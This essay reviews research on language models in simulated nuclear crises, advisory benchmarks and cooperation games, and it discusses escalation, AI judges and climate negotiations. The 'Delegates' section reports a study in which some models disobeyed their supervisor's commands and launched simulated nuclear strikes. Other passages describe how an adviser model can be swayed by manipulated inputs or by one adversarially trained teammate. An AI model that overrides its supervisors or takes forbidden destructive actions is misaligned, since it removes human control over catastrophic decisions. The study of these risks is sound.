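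The most useful comparison would put people in Payne's scenarios under the same scoring rules. If they also launched tactical strikes in most games, the rules would be a better explanation for the models' strikes than anything peculiar to AI. History isn't a good substitute for this test. Adl and Williams compare actions in their Greenland game with leaders' behavior in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015, but no state has used a nuclear weapon since the Second World War. Wargames with people are limited too, because the players know that nobody will die.

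Panda and Reddie object that games between AI models reveal little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) says its main aim is not to show that models mirror human leaders. The objection is strong when models are used as stand-ins for Washington and Beijing. It matters less when the aim is to learn how an AI adviser or delegate might behave, but such studies would need to give the models realistic instructions and update the results whenever developers released new models. All three of Payne's models now have successors, and none of the later studies described here repeats his tournament with the newer models.

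### Instructions that reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter adapted Rivera's game to test simple ways of making a model more cautious. They ran ten simulations of each version with a small model, Mistral 7B. One change lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The others added fewer than 50 words to the model's instructions.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
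|---|---|---|
| None, with a temperature of 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Asking it to balance its goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asking it to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

With the last instruction, no country used nuclear weapons in any of the ten simulations. A summary of research on escalation helped much less, reducing the score by 8 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

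That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they tested one small model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. In Payne's open-ended games, opponents exploited a model that was reliably restrained, so an instruction that makes a delegate calmer could also make it easier to coerce. General reflection may not be enough to prevent escalation either, since Payne's models assessed the risk of miscalculation every turn and still escalated.

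The language of the instructions can matter as well. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* examines whether cultural associations in a language's training data can strengthen restraint. Payne's games were all in English. If the effect of language holds more widely, two governments could get different advice from the same model because they wrote to it in different languages.

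### What sways a recommendation

*The Prompt War* also measured how much each of seven facts affects a model's willingness to recommend an invasion. GPT-4o mini's average score was 35 on a scale from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade). Strong public support at home raised the score by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. International condemnation lowered it by almost 10. Expected military deaths, economic damage and civilian deaths each had a smaller effect, with civilian deaths having the smallest.

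Other models' average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they mostly responded to the same facts. An official who wanted a war could therefore influence a model used as an adviser by giving it optimistic figures for public support and the chance of victory. A government could guard against this by having someone else supply the figures, or by asking how the recommendation would change if they were wrong.

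Once a war has started, an AI adviser may also propose targets. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 would respect the legal rule against attacking civilian targets. In 90 simulated conflicts, all three models chose some civilian targets. Llama did so about 3.5 times per simulation and Gemini 0.9 times. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as the conflicts went on, with the average score for simulated harm rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These were general-purpose models, so the results don't predict how a system adapted for military use would behave. But because the harm rose over time, buyers should test a system on a long simulated conflict as well as on its first day.

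### AI judges

When players write their own moves, as League and Dawson let them do, someone must decide what each move achieves. That judge is often another AI, which adds a source of error. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested this on 378 actions from nine runs of an exercise about a cybersecurity incident. A judge set the difficulty of each action, and a die roll then decided whether it succeeded. Epstein reran the AI judges with the same rolls.

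Between runs, 3 to 6 percent of outcomes changed when the judge could only adjust a difficulty from the rulebook, and 14 to 16 percent changed when it could set the difficulty freely. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only 8 because most of the reversals canceled out. In a crisis game, though, one early reversal could change how the rest of the game unfolds.

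Payne avoided this problem by using a scoring formula, but a formula can consistently favor one kind of behavior. A careful experiment would vary the formula and repeat the games with different judges.

### Advisers

Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark resembles an adviser's work more than a tournament does, because a model answers one question at a time and its answer has no consequences. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models answered 9,514 versions of them five times each. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers.

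GPT-5.2 took part in both this test and Payne's. The results differ less than they first appear to, because a game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model used them with probability 2 percent in each turn, it would do so in about 27 percent of games:

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28 for exactly 16 turns.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 64 percent of its games, so repetition alone doesn't explain the difference. The deadlines and the scoring are likely reasons for the rest.

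The advice in the benchmark was also unstable. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent of them a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. An official who asks only once could mistake a chance result for a considered judgment. Asking several times would reveal the disagreement, but consistent answers aren't necessarily safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

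As in the earlier foreign-policy benchmark, the advice varied by country. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and about 10 percent for the United States. This gap may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate of these recommendations by 4 to 8 percentage points in three of the eight models and had no significant effect on the other five.

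A model that is cautious in a crisis may still be uncooperative elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it advised against arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. The limited answer options may partly explain this. When the researchers let models propose their own answers to a sample of questions, the models rejected the offered choices in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and in all 14 they suggested conditional cooperation. A good adviser might well recommend this, since a conditional promise can make cooperation self-enforcing.

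None of these experiments measures how much a leader would rely on the advice. An AI adviser that recommends a nuclear threat in one answer out of five might have no influence on an experienced president, or it might make such threats seem normal. To find out, researchers would have to compare how officials handle the same simulated crisis with and without the AI's advice.

### Delegates

Payne's tournament is more informative about delegates, because no human could reject a move and each model's earlier choices affected the situation it faced later. The clearest risk it shows is that a delegate told to win a territorial dispute by a deadline may treat nuclear use as a way to win, even if the same model would have advised against it when asked a single question. A government that considers nuclear war far worse than losing the territory would have to make sure that the delegate's objective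 reflects this.

A government that delegates decisions to an AI model would need to know that the model would obey. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models newer than those Rivera tested. In simulations, some models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and carried out nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not remove the problem. A human override is of little use if the model can act before anyone uses it or can ignore it.

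A rival has an even harder task, because it can't easily verify that an AI delegate is restrained. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with a treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring neutrons, but no comparable measurement can establish what an AI delegate will do in a crisis.

A model's past behavior is an imperfect guide to what it will do next. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 repeatedly did less than it threatened for 18 turns. Gemini studied that record and predicted a conventional attack. On turn 19, with the deadline approaching, GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which the game's accident rule turned into strategic war.

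## How language models behave in cooperation problems

Language models cooperate much more readily in standard cooperation problems than they did in Payne's simulated crises, where no model made a concession. But the crisis game rewarded whichever side took more territory, while cooperation games let everyone gain, and the experiments used different models, so the comparison isn't fair. It is more useful to ask whether a model's cooperation depends on its situation making cooperation worthwhile. For several models, it apparently does not.

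### Repeated games with an uncertain end

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1. The models made 31,949 decisions. After each round, the match ended with a probability of 10, 25 or 75 percent, which the models were told. The chance of another round, 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25, works as a discount factor. Only 0.25 is below the 0.5 needed to sustain cooperation with these payoffs.

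Most tournaments began with two copies each of two language models and ten simple programs. One of the programs was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Everyone played everyone, and over five phases the players with the best scores gained copies while the worst lost them. The table shows how often the models cooperated:

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
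|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's behavior largely matched the theory. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when the future mattered least, and it was eliminated by the third phase of that tournament. Yet their average scores were almost the same, at 2.21 points per move for Gemini and 2.17 for GPT-4o mini. Gemini spread because the tournament rewarded players for beating the average, which is a form of relative gains. By the fourth phase, the only other survivor was a program that opens by defecting, so in nearly every match each side scored 1 point per round instead of 3. Survival in such a tournament is therefore a poor measure of how well a delegate would serve its government.

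The last tournament added Claude 3 Haiku and had a 10 percent chance of ending:

| | Cooperation overall | After being exploited | After exploiting the other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95.8% | 62.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.7% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% |

The models behave similarly until a player defects. Gemini rarely forgave, so a misunderstanding could turn into a lasting conflict. Claude forgave so often that exploiting it may have been worthwhile. It also returned to cooperation 39.7 percent of the time after both sides had defected. If it kept to these rates against a player that always defected, it would cooperate about half the time, and the defector would average about 3.1 points per round, slightly more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. By the same calculation, a defector would average only 1.9 points against GPT-4o mini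 and 1.6 against Gemini.

These figures come from small models that are now old, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. The difference at 75 percent is too large to dismiss as chance, but the smaller ones may not be reliable.

### Contributing when nothing is at stake

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models in a game about a shared catastrophe. Six players each start with 40 units and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps their remaining units; otherwise, everyone loses them with probability p.

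A player who pays an equal share of 20 keeps 20. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only if p is above 0.5. At p = 0.1, players who pay their share keep 20 each, while players in a group that pays nothing keep 36 on average.

Four of the five models paid about an equal share at every level of risk above zero, whereas groups of people reach the target mostly when the risk is high. Four models also paid when the risk was zero. Their behavior can't be altruism or caution, since the money then helped nobody and there was nothing to fear, and Huynh and colleagues call it a default.

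Neutral wording, without phrases such as "climate account" and "disaster," did little to change this behavior. When told that only their own payoff mattered, most models paid less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and its full share at high risk. Several models could correctly identify the strategy with the higher payoff at each level of risk but still paid the same amount.

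The models also adapted poorly to other players. When scripted partners contributed nothing, the target was out of reach, but no model consistently stopped contributing in response. In groups that mixed two models, one player that stopped contributing in the last round could make the group miss the target, even when its partners had each contributed exactly their share.

Huynh and colleagues then asked which model would spread if players copied those with higher payoffs. In a single group of six, the model that contributed least did best, because everyone faces the same catastrophe and whoever contributes less keeps more. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, a model that contributed exactly its share did best at moderate and high risk. Great powers are few and compare themselves mainly with each other, so the group of six seems closer to their situation. If each power copied the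 rival whose AI delegate had earned the highest payoff, they might all end up with delegates that contribute too little.

### One cooperative agent in a team

A government is more likely to consult several AI systems than one. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied teams of five agents that discuss each move and then decide by majority vote. Two teams play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each team gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets −6. The payoffs are multiplied by 3 in round 5, by 5 in round 8 and by 10 in round 10.

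The game comes in several versions with similar payoffs. In the climate version, cooperating means paying into an international resilience fund instead of putting domestic infrastructure first. In the pandemic version, it means joining a vaccine-sharing program instead of keeping doses at home.

Hsing and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on cooperative arguments that a larger model had written for five versions of a cooperation problem. They then tested it on three new versions: a trade war, the allocation of computer chips and an abstract game. Teams of five agents cooperated in 24.8 percent of rounds when none had been trained this way. Replacing one agent with a trained one raised this to 62.2 percent, and replacing all five raised it to 95.6 percent. Results were similar in the climate and pandemic versions, but the agent had trained on those.

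The average combines very different results. In a separate set of five runs, one trained agent raised cooperation from 38 to 80 percent in the chip version but only from 32 to 36 percent in the trade war. An agent trained on unrelated reasoning problems also raised the average to 41 percent, so part of the gain may not have come from cooperative arguments.

Persuasion seems to matter, since cooperation fell from 62 to 38 percent when the trained agent could state its vote but not argue for it. The result is harder to interpret for teams with three or four trained agents, which cooperated only 50 percent of the time under the same restriction. Three votes are a majority, so these agents could have made their team cooperate without persuading anyone. Perhaps the restriction also changed how they voted, or perhaps the 50 percent figure averages a cooperative team with an uncooperative opponent.

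The effect also works in reverse. One agent trained to argue for defection reduced cooperation from 62 to 13 percent in a team of Llama models. A rival that influenced one of a government's AI advisers might therefore change the whole group's advice.

A more basic concern is that the cooperative agents were trained to cooperate whatever the opponent did. Hsing and colleagues kept examples of this behavior and removed those that justified retaliation. A team that always cooperates gets 75 over the ten rounds against another such team, but loses 150 against one that always defects, which gains 150. A government would be rash to use an agent like this against a rival that knew about it. Conditional cooperation would be safer, but this training discouraged it.

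Persuasion within a team is also different from cooperation between states. In Hsing and colleagues' second experiment, 100 agents harvested two renewable resources and had to trade in pairs to survive. Even when 40 percent of the agents were trained cooperators, the others traded with one another no more successfully than before. Their success rate improved only when cooperators made up half the population, rising from about 35 to 38 percent overall, though the gain was much larger late in the simulation.

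### RICE-N and climate negotiations

*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022) introduced RICE-N, the best-known simulation of climate talks between AI agents. It adds negotiation to an established model of regional economies and the climate. Each region has an agent that learns by trial and error to maximize its own people's welfare from consumption, and none of the agents uses a language model. The agents choose how much to save, trade and cut emissions, and they negotiate every five years.

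Researchers have focused on two protocols. In Bilateral Negotiation, each region promises every other region a rate of emission cuts and requests one in return. A region must then meet the highest rate it has accepted. In Basic Club, regions that accept a common minimum rate form a club and put tariffs on regions that cut less.

Early results were mixed. *Exploring Global Climate Cooperation through AI* (2023) found that the original protocol reduced warming but lowered regions' welfare by up to 20 percent. A region that loses from an agreement has no obvious reason to keep it unless it is forced to. Wozny, Renting and colleagues (2023), in *AI4GCC*, developed Basic Club for a competition and found that it limited warming to 2.09°C over a century, compared with 4.43°C without negotiation, when the software prevented members from breaking their commitments. When members could defect, warming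 reached 3.20°C, so almost half the benefit disappeared. Wozny and colleagues acknowledged that RICE-N's sanctions did not affect the agents' rewards as expected, so this is weak evidence that tariffs can sustain a club.

The later results are more encouraging. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that both protocols significantly reduced warming, with a minor drop in production and a fairer division of costs. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), clubs with border tariffs sustained themselves in the configurations tested, but Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the agents reach a particular kind of equilibrium. The kind of equilibrium matters because agents that have stopped changing their behavior may simply have failed to find a profitable way out of an agreement.

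Learning agents can also fail to reach good agreements. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) proposed letting each country make its commitment conditional on the others' commitments. Rational countries should cooperate fully under this protocol, but the simulated agents struggled to find the best outcome, probably because their learning algorithm was too weak.

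Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, used a different climate model to study penalties for breaking promises. Four identical agents negotiated every year from 2016 to 2085. The table gives the range over three runs, and a reward closer to zero is better:

| Penalty | Collective reward | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|
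| None | −89.5 to −88.2 | 1.54 to 1.56°C |
| Low | −85.9 to −85.1 | 1.47 to 1.48°C |
| Medium | −85.6 to −85.3 | 1.47°C |
| High | −88.5 to −85.7 | 1.47 to 1.48°C |

Promises without penalties left the agents worse off than if all had made the same moderate effort, which would have given −87.1. Agents broke 5 to 15 of 69 commitments under a low penalty and none under a medium one. A high penalty made them avoid ambitious commitments. But peak warming hardly changed, and three runs are too few to show how harmful heavy penalties are. The penalties were also automatic, whereas in a real treaty some state would have to impose them, even though doing so would harm its own interests.

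### Preferences, recall and calculation

A language model might cooperate because training gave it a preference or habit of cooperating, because it recalls how people play a famous game, or because it calculates that cooperating will bring it better results in future rounds. A government needs to know which reason applies, since a habit persists even when a rival exploits it, and a remembered strategy may not suit a new situation.

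Training can instill cooperation. Five agents that Hsing and colleagues trained to cooperate did so in 95.6 percent of rounds, compared with 31 percent for five agents trained on general reasoning. A habit of cooperating also explains why models made payments to prevent a catastrophe that could not happen.

The evidence that models reason about the game comes mainly from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that Gemini was reasoning, since its cooperation collapsed when future rounds mattered little, and that models with access to the same literature played very differently. In one match with a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, Gemini miscalculated the expected length as four rounds instead of 1.33 and cooperated, which suggests that its stated reasoning affected its move.

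But textbooks also recommend defecting in a one-round game, so recall could explain much of this pattern. In the match with the wrong estimate, Gemini cited tit for tat's record of success. The models' different styles are also consistent with recall, because training could lead two models to learn different lessons from the same books. Better calculation doesn't necessarily bring more cooperation, either. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length become free riders in games where players contribute to a public good.

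An experiment could separate the three explanations by changing one payoff. Suppose a model plays a partner that cooperates until the model defects and then defects forever, and the model knows this. Each round has a 60 percent chance of leading to another, which makes the discount factor 0.6. With the usual payoffs, cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 0.5, so cooperating earns the model more. If mutual defection is worth 2 instead of 1, the requirement rises to 2/3, and defecting earns more. The experiment should use an unfamiliar story and avoid the words "cooperate" and "defect."

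| Explanation | Mutual defection worth 1 | Mutual defection worth 2 | One round only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation of its own score | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Recall of the famous game | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Strong preference for cooperating | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

A model could also combine a mild preference for cooperating with calculation of its own payoff. It would still switch to defection as another round became less likely, but at a lower probability than a selfish player would. Varying that probability in small steps would reveal the difference. A condition like Huynh and colleagues' zero-risk condition, in which contributing helps nobody, would distinguish concern for others from habit.

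### From symmetric games to treaties

Even a model that passed this test might do badly in treaty negotiations. In Huynh and colleagues' game, six identical players must raise 120 units, so they can settle on the obvious solution of paying 20 each without bargaining. If one player instead had 80 units and the other five had 32 each, they could still pay 20 each, or everyone could pay half, which is 40 for the rich player and 16 for each of the others. If a shortfall has a 90 percent chance of causing catastrophe, both divisions are equilibria. But if each side insists on the division that suits it, the rich player pays 20, the others pay 16 each, and the group raises only 100. Real climate talks often involve this kind of dispute.

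The players also know the target, the risk and what everyone has paid. Most groups of students failed when they were uncertain about the threshold, and Huynh and colleagues did not test how models respond to such uncertainty. A state negotiating a treaty may not know how much a rival's emission cuts really cost, or whether the rival will report them honestly.

Players in these games also cannot stay out, whereas in the basic climate model the temptation to stay out limits a treaty to three members. Agents in RICE-N can choose whether to join a club, but they learn over many simulated histories, while states have only one to learn from. A more informative experiment would have different language models play with unequal costs that they could conceal, an uncertain threshold and the right to leave.
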